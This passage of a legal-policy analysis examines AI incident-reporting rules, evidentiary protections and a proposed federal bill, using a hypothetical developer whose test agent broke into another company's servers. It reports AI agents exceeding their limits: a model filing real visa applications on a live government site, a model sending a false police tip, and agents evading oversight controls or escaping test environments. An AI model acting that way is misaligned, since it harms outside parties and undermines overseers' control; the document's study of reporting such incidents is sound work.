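The FRONTIER Act can't require anything until Congress passes it. Meanwhile, the White House told AI developers in October 2026 that they must report incidents, and in November it recommended leniency for some companies that do. Neither step changed who could obtain Developer A's report.

### Twenty visa applications

Anthropic had asked a model under test to fill out a practice copy of a U.S. government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there, as Hoefer recounts. It filed one visa application in May and 19 in August, all incomplete. The department processed none and said its systems were never compromised.

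*Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that Anthropic notified the State Department of incidents on October 8. The next day, the company published a report that confirmed several incidents without naming the affected systems. The White House's Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI) then said that every AI company must disclose and remedy such incidents. The Force called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, but it named no penalty or means of enforcement.

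The Force is a group of officials chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) first reported that it adopted its charter on October 15. The adoption started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force's leaders warned companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but did not discuss any new laws or rules at their meeting. Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, took on the job of building a system for developers to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards).

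A President generally needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to give orders to private companies, as the Supreme Court held in 1952 when it ruled against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. The Force might find that authority in an existing statute. Without it, Developer A could decline to report and break no federal law, though a company that sells to the government might be reluctant to do so. On November 30, Fischer and Presta wrote that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

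An order to report immediately would not have helped much in another case that Anthropic disclosed. One of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticized the delay of roughly two months, but most of it passed before Anthropic knew. A deadline that runs from discovery can't shorten the time before discovery, and it gives developers a small incentive to look less carefully for incidents.

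### What the voluntary practices ask for

On October 16, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while companies train and test AI agents.

Hoefer explains the two main definitions. In a "control incident", an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the policies, controls or security measures that limit its task or keep it under human oversight. The event counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer, but not if the main cause was an outsider directing the agent, for example through instructions hidden in a web page. A "control near-miss" is an event that stopped short of a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

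These definitions fit the events of 2026 much better than California's definition does. The visa applications and the break-in by Developer A's agent both look like control incidents, even though the visa applications hurt nobody and would fall far below most of SB 53's thresholds.

The practices also call for developers to preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, analyze the root cause and write an after-action report. Following them therefore creates the engineer's analysis, which Company B can demand in discovery. Ignoring them is also risky, because courts often let plaintiffs cite voluntary safety standards as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

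Developers can share incidents and near misses with any of the three agencies, and the choice could affect whether the public can obtain the report. A 1959 law lets the NSA withhold information about its activities from FOIA requesters. After Google announced in 2010 that hackers had attacked it, a privacy group asked the NSA for its communications with the company. In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. NSA* (2012), the D.C. Circuit let the agency refuse to say whether any existed. NIST has no comparable law, so a journalist who asked it for A's report would usually face only the ordinary FOIA exemptions. A report to CISA might qualify for protection under two older statutes.

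### Leniency for whom?

The Force met again on November 12, and published accounts disagree about which companies it wanted to help.

*Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune based on the official statement, separates two topics. Michael described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents. The officials also discussed how critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies, could disclose vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences.

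Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes a newsletter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. According to the summary, the Force wanted federal agencies to show "regulatory flexibility" for at least 12 months toward any company that volunteers information in good faith about its security flaws and incidents. The summary describes these companies as ones affected by AI-driven cyberattacks.

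Two other accounts say the promise covers AI developers. They are a blog post by the software vendor Emergent, *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, and a story in the French trade publication LeMagIT, *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026). The LeMagIT story says the Force encouraged regulators not to crack down on AI companies whose models carry out cyberattacks.

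The promise was probably meant for victims. The Force argued that existing cybersecurity standards may be outdated because AI has made attacks more dangerous. That argument supports leniency for a hacked company whose defenses used to be adequate, but it has little to do with a developer whose own agent did the hacking. Company B might therefore get leniency for reporting the break-in, especially if it runs critical infrastructure, while Developer A would get only the October warning. Developer A could argue that it too had reported a cybersecurity incident in good faith, but relying on that argument would be risky.

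### What an executive promise can do

Even if the promise did cover developers, it would give Developer A limited protection.

A President can tell federal agencies to be lenient where they have discretion, and courts rarely review a decision not to enforce a law. The promise could therefore spare A some investigations and fines while it lasted. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson helps lead the Force, although his agency has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI.

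But 12 months is short compared with the five years the government usually has to seek a civil penalty or bring criminal charges. Unless the promise covers a reported incident permanently, an agency could receive A's report in December 2026 and use it against A in 2028. A new President could also withdraw the promise in January 2029, before the five years are over.

A might then argue that it had relied on the government's word. Courts enforce written agreements not to prosecute but seldom hold the government to an informal assurance. The entertainer Bill Cosby succeeded with such an argument. A Pennsylvania prosecutor had publicly declined to charge him, and Cosby then testified in a civil suit without claiming his right against self-incrimination. A later prosecutor used the testimony to convict him, and the state's highest court overturned the conviction in 2021. A's argument would be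 weaker because a company has no right against self-incrimination to give up.

The promise would not bind Company B, a state Attorney General or a foreign government. It also couldn't create a privilege, which under Rule 501 must come from a federal statute, a Supreme Court rule or a court's own ruling. It couldn't satisfy FOIA's Exemption 3 either, because that requires a statute. The paper company in the 1961 census case lost even though a presidential proclamation supported its position.

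The President has one power over secrecy that doesn't depend on a new statute, which is classification. FOIA's Exemption 1 covers information properly classified under an executive order, so the government could keep some reports from journalists by classifying the parts whose release would endanger national security. This would rarely help A in Company B's lawsuit, because B would ask for A's own logs and analysis.

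### Two laws that already protect voluntary reports

Congress has twice given companies legal protection for volunteering security information. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers technical details of cyber threats, and the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 covers threats to critical infrastructure.

In mid-November 2026 the 2015 Act was in force but due to expire in December. It had lapsed for about six weeks in the fall of 2025, and Congress had since extended it only for short periods. Geller (2026) reports in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* that associations of infrastructure operators want a ten-year renewal. If the Act lapses again, information that companies shared before the lapse will stay protected.

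| | 2015 Act | 2002 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Information covered | "Cyber threat indicators", such as a security flaw or a method of attack, and defenses against them | Nonpublic information about attacks on critical infrastructure, its weaknesses and its operating problems |
| Public-records requests | Exempt under FOIA and state law | Exempt under FOIA and state law |
| Existing privileges | Sharing does not waive them | Sharing does not waive them |
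| Regulators | May not use the information to regulate the company's lawful activities | May not use it directly in a civil lawsuit |
| Private plaintiffs | Can't sue over the sharing itself, but can sue over the incident | May not use it directly in a civil lawsuit, if the company submitted it in good faith |
| Prosecutors | May use it for hacking and certain other crimes | May use it for criminal investigations and prosecutions |

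The 2015 Act would protect only part of Developer A's report. A description of the flaw that let the agent into Company B's servers would probably be a cyber threat indicator, but a statement that A's staff had ignored a warning would not be. The visa incident might involve no indicator, because the model used a public form in the ordinary way.

To get the 2015 Act's protection from lawsuits over the sharing, A would also generally have to send electronic reports through the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA. The Act lets the President designate another agency to run an additional channel, but not the Defense Department or the NSA. If the Pentagon ran Michael's planned system, a report sent only there might therefore not get that protection.

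The 2002 Act comes closer to what A needs. It could cover the engineer's analysis as well as the technical details, and it contains a use restriction. But the information must relate to infrastructure so vital that losing it would seriously harm national security, the economy or public health. The Act would fit well if A's agent had entered a power company's control system, but B might be too small or too easily replaced to qualify. A would also have to submit the report to the Department of Homeland Security with a statement claiming the Act's protection.

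Neither law solves the problem of A's own copy. In *County of Santa Clara v. Superior Court* (2009), a California county cited the 2002 Act in refusing to release its digital map of land parcels, which it had submitted to the Department of Homeland Security. A state appeals court held that the Act's limits on disclosure applied to those who received protected information from the government, not to the county that had submitted it. Company B could argue the same about A's files.

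### Is a "mandatory" report still voluntary?

The 2002 Act protects only voluntary reports, which it defines as reports an agency receives without using its legal authority to compel them. If the Force's October statement were legally binding, reporting under it could make Developer A lose the Act's protection.

A court would probably look at the government's actual authority rather than the Force's description. The D.C. Circuit did so in *Center for Auto Safety v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2001), a FOIA case about airbags. The agency had demanded information from carmakers without first obtaining the clearance that the Paperwork Reduction Act requires. It therefore couldn't enforce the demand, and the court treated the companies' answers as voluntary, regardless of what anyone had believed at the time.

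The question mattered because *Critical Mass*, the 1992 case about nuclear safety reports, made it easier to keep business information secret, but only if the company had volunteered it. A company that had to submit information usually still needed to show that disclosure would cause it competitive harm. The advocacy group in *Critical Mass* warned that agencies and companies would agree to call submissions voluntary to keep them secret. The majority answered that FOIA doesn't oblige agencies to use their powers to make as much information public as possible. The distinction has mattered less since the Supreme Court rejected the competitive-harm test in 2019.

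The Justice Department's policy on corporate crime gives the most credit to companies that disclose misconduct they had no existing obligation to report. A company can't easily get that credit for a report the government calls mandatory, so the White House's reporting demand conflicts with its November promise of leniency.

California's law creates the opposite problem, since its records exemption clearly covers only reports of critical safety incidents, which developers must generally file. A developer unsure whether it must report therefore can't tell which law, if either, will protect what it sends.

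### One standard or two?

Whether volunteered reports need more protection depends partly on how a company weighs reporting against silence. Suppose reporting the break-in would cost Developer A $10 million in damages and penalties. If A stays silent, there is a 20% chance that someone finds out, and discovery would cost A $20 million. Silence then costs $4 million on average, so a company that cared only about money would not report. An additional $30 million fine for concealment would make the two choices equally expensive, as would legal protection that cut the cost of reporting to $4 million.

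Now suppose A has a near miss. Reporting it would cost only $1 million, mostly in regulatory attention, but the chance of discovery is 1% and discovery would cost $2 million. A fine would have to reach $98 million to make reporting worthwhile, even though the report costs a tenth as much as in the earlier example. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million. The costs and odds in this example are invented, but fines generally work best when someone else is likely to discover the incident. Near misses often leave no trace outside the company.

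This is the main argument for two standards of protection. A legislature could require reports of serious incidents, enforce that duty with fines, and give the reports modest protection, while giving voluntary reports of near misses much stronger protection. Because nobody is hurt in a near miss, protecting the report doesn't deprive a victim of evidence. Aviation already works somewhat like this. The FAA will usually waive the penalty for a pilot who reports an inadvertent violation to NASA within ten days, but not if the violation involved an accident or a crime.

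The record in 2026 also suggests that voluntary reporting isn't enough for serious incidents. The Express Tribune notes that OpenAI and other companies often disclosed their agents' breakouts weeks or months later, in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. GovAI adds that the voluntary investigations that followed some of these incidents were limited in scope and left important questions unanswered. But Anthropic reported the visa applications itself when no law clearly required it to.

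The Constitution also treats compelled and volunteered statements differently, but only for people. Companies have had no Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination since *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), so Congress could require A to report facts that would help convict it. A's engineer does have the privilege, so the government can't force her to write an account that incriminates her unless it agrees not to use the account, or evidence derived from it, to prosecute her. If she volunteers the account, she generally loses that protection.

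A private employer can usually demand an explanation and dismiss an engineer who refuses. But in *United States v. Connolly* (2019), a federal judge in New York found that prosecutors had in effect outsourced their investigation to Deutsche Bank. A trader had to give interviews to the bank's lawyers to keep his job, and the judge therefore treated those interviews as compelled by the government. If federal officials closely directed A's internal investigation, the engineer could similarly argue that the government had compelled the explanation.

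The case for protecting voluntary and required reports on the same terms is mainly practical. A often won't know within 72 hours whether its incident is serious enough to trigger a duty to report. If A could lose legal protection by guessing wrong, its lawyers will want to settle the question before anyone files, which delays the warning. The engineer's analysis is also equally useful to the government and equally dangerous to A whether or not the law required it. Congress chose a single standard in its 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks.

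A single secrecy standard for required and voluntary reports makes more sense, because an engineer deciding what to write shouldn't have to predict how a court will classify the report. Penalties may need separate standards, because a company that volunteers a near miss has done more to earn a reduced fine than one that merely obeys a reporting law.

A voluntary scheme, such as the one in the House bill H.R. 9333, can't fine developers for staying silent, so it depends on making reports safe to file. Nobody yet knows how much protection AI developers would need before they reported. GovAI's proposed pilot of safe harbors could produce some evidence if it set fixed conditions and counted the near misses that companies reported before and after. The White House's 12 months of leniency would be a poor substitute for that experiment, because if few developers came forward, they might have distrusted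 a promise that the government could withdraw, and might have reported more under a statute.

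## The AI Incident Reporting Act and the cyber law it resembles

The White House's promise of leniency could end with the next President, and it never bound Company B. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill before Congress, would keep Developer A's report from journalists and mostly out of lawsuits and enforcement actions against A. The FRONTIER Act and the three state laws offer much less protection.

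Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on June 25, 2026, as H.R. 9477. The House referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, and in July it had no cosponsors or amendments. Moran's office posted a print of the bill dated two days before its introduction.

Most of the protections in section 2(d) of Moran's bill have a counterpart in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). CIRCIA protects companies that report being hacked, but Moran's bill would give similar protection to a company whose own model did the hacking, so the same words can have quite different effects.

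### What A would have to report

The bill would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to designate the models and developers that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. The Secretary would set the thresholds, which could depend on a model's capabilities rather than its training compute. A designated developer would have seven days to report once it knew, or reasonably believed, that "reportable activity" had occurred.

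Reportable activity includes a model's attempts to evade human oversight or gain unauthorized access to systems. It also includes theft of model weights, dangerous cyber or weapons capabilities, and signs that a model can speed up AI development without being prompted to. What Developer A's agent did would probably qualify. The bill excludes behavior that a developer elicits solely through a test designed to elicit it, but A's test was not meant to produce a break-in at a real company.

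Attempts count even if they fail, so the Secretary would also receive reports of many near misses. A separate clause covers serious events that only luck or an outsider prevented. Hoefer argues that a large enough collection of reports can show which control failures recur and which safeguards catch them, and a system that left out failed attempts couldn't show that.

The report must give the date when A discovered the incident and any known or suspected cause, including a failure of the safeguards. The basic reports in California and under the FRONTIER Act need not include either. A would therefore have to tell the Secretary much of what its engineer had found, and a violation could cost up to $2 million a day. Because A would have to disclose more, the protections matter more to it than they would in California.

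### The 2022 Act is still waiting for its rule

Under the 2022 Act, critical infrastructure companies will have to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. These duties begin only when CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, issues a final rule. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 but missed its October 2025 deadline to finish it. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (July 2026) attributed some of the delay to a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security.

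The rule reached the White House for review on October 1 and was still pending on November 10, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA. Companies that report voluntarily can seek protection under the 2002 Act on infrastructure information. The law firm Wiley Rein's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026) notes that the final text isn't public and that it is unclear how much CISA changed in response to comments.

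No company has yet had to file a report under the 2022 Act, so courts have had little chance to interpret its protections, and the comparison with Moran's bill has to be based on the wording. The table compares section 2(d) of the bill with section 681e of Title 6 of the U.S. Code, *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government*.

| | Moran's bill, section 2(d) | 2022 Act, section 681e |
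|---|---|---|
| Public-records requests | Exempts submitted information from FOIA, and from any state or local law "that requires disclosure of information or records" | Exempts reports from FOIA, and from state, tribal and local records, open-meetings and similar laws |
| Existing privileges | Submitting information waives none of them | Submitting a report waives none of them |
| Evidence and discovery | Bars the report, and material created for the "sole purpose" of reporting, in cases against the developer that filed it | Bars the same kinds of material in any trial, hearing or other proceeding |
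| Regulation and enforcement | No government may use submitted information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it | No government may do so with information "obtained solely through" a report, unless it accepts reports to CISA in place of its own |
| Sharing within the federal government | Allowed where appropriate; the protections follow the information | Allowed only for listed purposes |
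| Lawsuits over the act of reporting | No protection | Barred for required reports |
| Voluntary reports | No provision | Protected, except from lawsuits over the act of reporting |

### Journalists and the lawyer's memo

Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the bill cites FOIA's Exemption 3 by paragraph. A journalist who asked the Commerce Department for A's report would probably get nothing, not even the date of the break-in. The bill doesn't require the Secretary to publish a summary either. Under the 2022 Act, CISA must quickly turn reports into anonymized warnings for others who might be at risk. Moran's bill has no similar clause, so the Secretary would be allowed but not required to warn other developers about the flaw that let A's agent out.

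The override of state disclosure laws would fix a weakness of the FRONTIER Act, under which every state that received a report could release its copy. Congress can override such laws. In *Reno v. Condon* (2000), the Supreme Court upheld a federal law that stops states from releasing drivers' personal information.

But Moran's wording covers too much. Merken and Scarcella note that every state requires companies to notify people whose personal data has leaked. Such a law "requires disclosure of information", so if A had told the Secretary about a leak, the bill could be read to stop A from giving victims the notice that state law requires. A court would probably avoid that result by reading the clause as one about public records. The 2022 Act prevents that reading by listing records laws and "similar" laws.

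The non-waiver clause would protect the lawyer's memo if A attached it to the report. The clause explicitly covers lawyer-client privilege and work product, meaning papers prepared for a lawsuit. The 2022 Act has only a general phrase, which should have the same effect.

### Evidence and discovery

The bill bars discovery of the report in a case against A, and it doesn't distinguish between the government's copy and A's. A's copy is therefore protected, unlike the paper company's in the 1961 census case. The bar covers "any" civil or criminal action, which should include cases in state courts.

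A can't use the report either. If Company B accused A of covering up the break-in, A could not show the jury its prompt and candid report, though it could presumably prove in other ways that it had filed one.

Material that A created for the "sole purpose" of preparing or submitting the report gets the same protection. That would cover drafts and emails about what to file, but usually not the engineer's analysis, because an engineer also investigates a failure in order to fix it, and courts have often read such purpose tests strictly in disputes over data-breach investigations.

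A careful company could respond by writing a frank explanation for the Secretary, which B couldn't obtain, and keeping its working notes guarded, because B could obtain those. The government would be better informed, but B might end up with less information than it can get today, and A's engineers would have a poorer record to learn from.

The 2022 Act also provides that its bar creates no defense to the discovery of other material. Moran's bill omits that sentence. Under the bill, A could argue that its computer logs became part of the report when A attached them. The argument is weak, because the logs existed before anyone thought of a report, but adding the sentence would save B from having to litigate it.

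The bill is also unclear about what happens before a case begins. A grand jury investigation is not yet a "criminal action" against A, and a grand jury subpoena is not exactly discovery. The 2022 Act's phrase "other proceeding" fits grand jury investigations better. The federal wiretap law is clearer than both, because it bars illegally intercepted conversations from proceedings before courts, grand juries and legislative committees. It also bars evidence derived from those conversations, which neither Moran's bill nor the 2022 Act does expressly.

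### One missing word

The enforcement bar in the 2022 Act covers only information that a government obtained "solely" through a report to CISA. Cooley's *CISA opens notice and comment process on CIRCIA draft regulations* emphasizes that word, which matters to companies that also report to bodies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC can use a fact it learns from a company's filing, even if the company also reported that fact to CISA.

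The bar in Moran's bill covers "information submitted under this section", without the word "solely". If Developer A told both the Secretary and Cal OES that its staff had ignored a warning, California's Attorney General would argue that the state had learned this from the report to Cal OES. A would answer that the fact was still information submitted to the Secretary. The exception for independent evidence favors California, but adding "solely" would avoid the dispute.

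Without it, A also has a reason to put every damaging fact into its federal report. That would help the Secretary understand the incident, but it would also let A claim that any later enforcement action relied on something A had submitted.

The 2022 Act also makes an exception for a regulator that lets companies meet its own reporting rules by filing with CISA. The regulator gives up a separate report but can still use the one filed with CISA. California's SB 53 already lets Cal OES accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule. Under Moran's bill, California would lose evidence by accepting federal compliance, because its Attorney General couldn't use the federal report to enforce the rest of SB 53. The state would have good reason to keep requiring its own report, and A would have to file twice.

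The word "regulate" causes a different problem. If A's report showed that a common method of isolating test environments didn't work, a regulator might want to require every developer to use a better one. That rule would regulate A using information from A's own report. The 2022 Act expressly lets reports inform cybersecurity rules. Moran's bill doesn't, though a federal agency could probably rely on the exception for risks to public safety. A state could not, because that exception covers only the Secretary and other federal agencies.

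### Who else in government would see it

The Secretary could share A's report with other federal agencies, including intelligence and law enforcement agencies, and the protections would still apply. An FTC lawyer who received the report from Commerce would face the same restrictions as the Secretary.

Those restrictions forbid particular uses and allow all others. The Pentagon could read the report and decide not to buy A's models, since a purchasing decision neither regulates A nor enforces anything against it. The 2022 Act instead permits only the uses it lists, including cybersecurity, responding to specific threats of death or serious harm, and prosecuting crimes that arise from the reported incident. Under that Act, an agency could use a report to choose a supplier only if it could call that a cybersecurity purpose.

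The Secretary would also have to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs of a report within 48 hours if it presents an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, and within 30 days of receiving any supplemental report. Informing them "of" a report could mean sending a short notice or the whole document.

The bill's clause on sharing would not bind Congress, because it covers "agencies" and the definition it borrows from administrative law excludes Congress. The Constitution also protects what members say in legislative proceedings. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting, and the Supreme Court held that the government couldn't prosecute him for it. If a committee chair read out A's report, B still couldn't use the document as evidence against A, but B would know which records to ask for.

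### Three exceptions

The bill's evidence and enforcement bars cannot limit a federal agency's use of information to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent" a risk to national security or public safety. An agency clearly needs some power of this kind. If A's report showed that its agent was still loose, the government should be able to act without waiting to learn the same thing elsewhere.

But an agency could describe most enforcement as preventing a risk. The FTC might say that a large fine would make A and its competitors more careful. If a court accepted that, the exception would cancel the enforcement bar. A court could instead allow orders that stop a present danger and refuse penalties for past conduct, so that both clauses had some effect, but the text doesn't make that distinction. The 2022 Act's permission to respond to threats requires a "specific" threat and is not written as an exception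 to the enforcement bar.

Another exception lets the Secretary use a report to check compliance with the reporting duty and enforce it. If the report showed that A had filed 12 days late, the maximum penalty would be $24 million. The bill sets no safety standards, so the Secretary couldn't use this exception to punish A for poor safeguards.

The Secretary could also subpoena records to check whether A had complied. The bill doesn't settle whether these records count as "submitted" and are therefore protected. Under the 2022 Act, a company that answers CISA's request for information keeps the protections. If CISA has to issue a subpoena, it may pass the results to the Attorney General or a regulator for prosecution or enforcement, according to Alston & Bird's summary of the proposed rule. This sensibly gives companies a reason to answer the request. Under Moran's bill, A might conceal an incident,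 hand over its records only when subpoenaed, and still claim that no regulator could use them.

The last exception preserves anyone's liability for the incident if that liability "can be established" from information obtained independently of the report. Company B could therefore still sue A, using its own server records, A's logs and the testimony of A's staff.

How much evidence this exception leaves available depends on the incident. The victim of a break-in has its own evidence, but there may be no outside evidence of a near miss inside A's offices. In that case, the restriction on using the report would work almost like immunity, which is easier to accept when nobody was hurt.

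### Who has to prove independence?

The bill doesn't say who bears the burden of proving that evidence came from an independent source. The issue would arise mainly with government agencies. B would never have seen the report, so B's evidence would nearly always be independent.

For example, A's report might state that an engineer posted a warning in an internal chat channel on February 10. The FTC could then receive the report from Commerce, subpoena that day's messages and find the warning. Under the 2022 Act, the FTC could probably use the messages, because it didn't obtain them solely through the report. A commentary published by Federal News Network calls this a critical weakness of CISA's proposed rule, since officials could use a protected report to find the same data elsewhere.

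Moran's bill gives A a better argument. The FTC used the report to find the messages, so it didn't obtain them independently. But the FTC might reply that B had already complained and it would have asked for the chat records anyway. The words "can be established" help the FTC, because they could cover evidence the FTC would have found without the report.

A judge would have arguments for placing the burden of proof on either side. The FTC might bear it because people who rely on an exception to a statute usually have to prove that the exception applies. But A might bear it instead, since people who resist discovery usually have to prove that a protection covers the document. When the government compels a person to testify under a grant of immunity, the Supreme Court requires prosecutors to prove that their evidence came from a source wholly independent of the testimony (*Kastigar v. United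 States*, 1972). That rule comes from the Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination, which companies don't have, so a judge wouldn't have to apply it to A.

The *Kastigar* rule can be very hard to satisfy. In 1987, Congress gave Oliver North, a White House aide, immunity for his televised testimony about secret arms sales to Iran. Prosecutors had sealed much of their evidence before he testified. The D.C. Circuit still set aside his convictions in 1990, because prosecutors had not shown that their witnesses were uninfluenced by his testimony. A rule that strict could stop the FTC from bringing a case it would have brought anyway.

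The fairest solution is probably to make an agency that has received the report prove independence, but only to the standard of more likely than not. Only the FTC knows which of its staff read A's report and when. The bill does not require a log of everyone who opened the report or a dated file of what the FTC already knew, though together these would settle many disputes.

### Developer A's documents

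The table shows how the bill would apply if the Secretary had designated A's model before the incident. It covers a lawsuit by Company B against A, a lawsuit by B against the cloud company that hosted A's test, and an FTC case against A.

| Document | B sues A | B sues A's cloud host | FTC case against A |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report, including A's copy | Protected | Probably discoverable | Barred, unless the safety exception applies |
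| Drafts and emails written only for the report | Protected | Probably discoverable | Barred, unless the safety exception applies |
| Engineer's analysis | Discoverable, unless written only for the report | Discoverable | Usable if obtained independently |
| Computer logs | Discoverable | Discoverable | Usable if obtained independently |
| Lawyer's memo | Privileged | Privileged | Privileged |
| A separate report to Cal OES | Probably discoverable | Probably discoverable | Disputed, because it contains the same information |

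B would keep most of its evidence but lose A's own summary of what happened, which is useful mainly because it puts the dates, causes and warnings in one place. B could rebuild much of that summary from the logs and by questioning A's staff, but doing so would cost more.

The bill protects a report "submitted under this section", so A's separate report to Cal OES stays open to discovery even if it contains the same facts. How much A exposes this way depends on what other laws require it to report. A could limit its state report to the few facts that California requires, but it would have less freedom in Europe, where the Code of Practice calls for a root cause analysis.

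If the Secretary had not yet designated the model, even the federal report might be unprotected, because A would have had no duty to submit it "under this section". Reports from smaller developers and voluntary reports of minor incidents might be unprotected for the same reason. The 2022 Act, by contrast, protects voluntary reports from discovery, public release and use by regulators, so a company unsure whether it must report can file without risking those protections.

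### Lawsuits against everyone else

The middle column of the table shows the bill's most serious gap. The evidence bar applies only in cases "against the covered model developer that submitted the report". If B sued the cloud host, the case would not be against A, so B could subpoena A, a non-party, for the report. The cloud host would probably want the report too, to show that A had left the way out open. The judge could limit who saw it, but B's lawyers would learn what it contained and could use that to plan a case against A.

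A customer that used A's agent could face the same kind of lawsuit, and shareholders could bring one against A's chief executive personally. The report would also be unprotected in a case that A brought, for example against an insurer that refused to pay for the break-in.

The 2022 Act avoids all this by barring reports from any proceeding, but a total bar could keep evidence from a criminal defendant. If prosecutors charged an outside hacker with directing the agent, for example, A's report might show that the agent had acted alone. Congress could instead bar the report from all civil cases and let a criminal defendant ask a judge for it.

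The bill also lacks the 2022 Act's bar on lawsuits over the act of reporting. If A's report described a customer's confidential project, the customer could sue A for revealing it to the government. A could answer that the law required the disclosure, but only if it had disclosed no more than required.

### Deliberate wrongdoing and the people who report it

Section 2(d) has no exception for willful misconduct. If A's executives had knowingly let the agent attack outside companies, their report would get the same protection as an honest account of an accident. Prosecutors could still bring charges using independent evidence, but they couldn't put the report before a jury in a case against A, even if it amounted to a confession.

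In this respect the bill protects a possible wrongdoer more than the 2022 Act protects a victim, because the 2022 Act at least lets federal officials use a company's report to investigate crimes arising from the incident.

Someone who lies in the report might also escape criminal punishment. Knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency is a crime, but a prosecutor would normally need to show the jury the statement to prove it. The evidence bar's exception for enforcing the reporting duty would allow a civil fine, but it doesn't clearly allow a prosecution under the separate law on false statements. The 2022 Act's evidence bar raises the same question, though CISA's proposed rule includes a penalty for false statements.

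Congress has made this kind of mistake before. In 1906, a federal judge in Chicago dismissed antitrust charges against meatpacking executives because they had given information to the Commissioner of Corporations, an official in the Department of Commerce and Labor. Critics called the result an "immunity bath". Within months, Congress limited immunity to people who testified under oath in response to a subpoena.

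The 1906 ruling freed the executives and left their companies to face trial. Moran's bill would do the reverse, because it protects only the developer that submitted the report. Prosecutors could use A's report against the chief executive or the engineer who wrote it. An engineer who understood this might be less candid than her employer wanted, even though the protections are meant to secure candor.

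The bill doesn't bar A from punishing an employee who reports an incident to the Secretary. It also doesn't clearly protect what she reports, because only developers submit reports under section 2. Ordinary FOIA exemptions might prevent a journalist from getting her name, but she would have to rely on other laws, such as California's, for protection against retaliation.

### Supporters and critics

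Moran presents the bill as a way for the government to learn about dangerous AI before a disaster. Merken and Scarcella quote the sponsor of a bill, evidently this one, calling it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". In *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from the Office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI says leaders need to identify risks early enough to respond. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network says the bill would give the government a "reliable window" into dangerous capabilities without dictating how companies innovate.

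Moran also says in the press release that AI should not flourish "without accountability". The release mentions protection for sensitive and classified information but not the bars on evidence and enforcement, so the endorsements don't show whether these groups support those bars. The bars are the part of the bill that companies like Company B have most reason to oppose and that a developer's lawyers would read first.

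Developers might complain about Moran's bill much as industry complained about the 2022 Act. Many people who commented on CISA's proposed rule wanted it to cover less, require less work and fit better with other federal reporting duties, Mascellino reports. Moran's bill would add another deadline to the 72 hours in New York and Illinois and the 15 days in California, without overriding those laws.

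The other House bill would have NIST run a voluntary reporting program and a national database of AI flaws, according to the House Science Committee's summary, *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*. The summary describes common definitions and technical standards but no legal protection for companies that take part.

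## Data-breach investigations: separating facts from safety analysis

Moran's bill would protect the engineer's analysis only if she wrote it for the "sole purpose" of preparing or submitting the report. Hacked companies have fought over a similar question for more than a decade, because they need to find out what went wrong and also expect lawsuits. By 2021, only a handful had protected their investigations as work product, according to McGuireWoods' *Another Company Loses a Data Breach Investigation Work Product Claim*. Their cases suggest that a purpose test works poorly for safety investigations. A statute could instead protect the analysis in a report while letting Company B obtain the facts.

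### A fact and a statement about it

The basic rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). In 1976, accountants found that a foreign subsidiary of the drugmaker Upjohn had paid foreign officials to win government business. The company's general counsel sent its foreign managers a questionnaire, then interviewed them and about 33 other people. Upjohn voluntarily gave the SEC a preliminary report and sent a copy to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which opened an investigation and demanded the questionnaires and interview notes.

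The Court held that the employees' answers were privileged because they had given them to the company's lawyers to help the company get legal advice. But the privilege covered only the communication, so the IRS could still ask an employee about the payments, though not about what he had told the lawyer. He couldn't refuse to answer merely because he had told the lawyer the same thing. The IRS had already interviewed about 25 of the employees, so in the Court's view it was no worse off than if they had never spoken to the lawyers.

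Litigants still misread this rule. McGuireWoods' *Upjohn's Potentially Ambiguous Statement Leads Another Litigant Astray* (2025) describes a former deputy sheriff in Colorado who cited the Court's statement about facts when seeking notes from a lawyer's investigation of her complaint. That statement would allow her to question witnesses about the same events, but it doesn't entitle her to the lawyer's notes.

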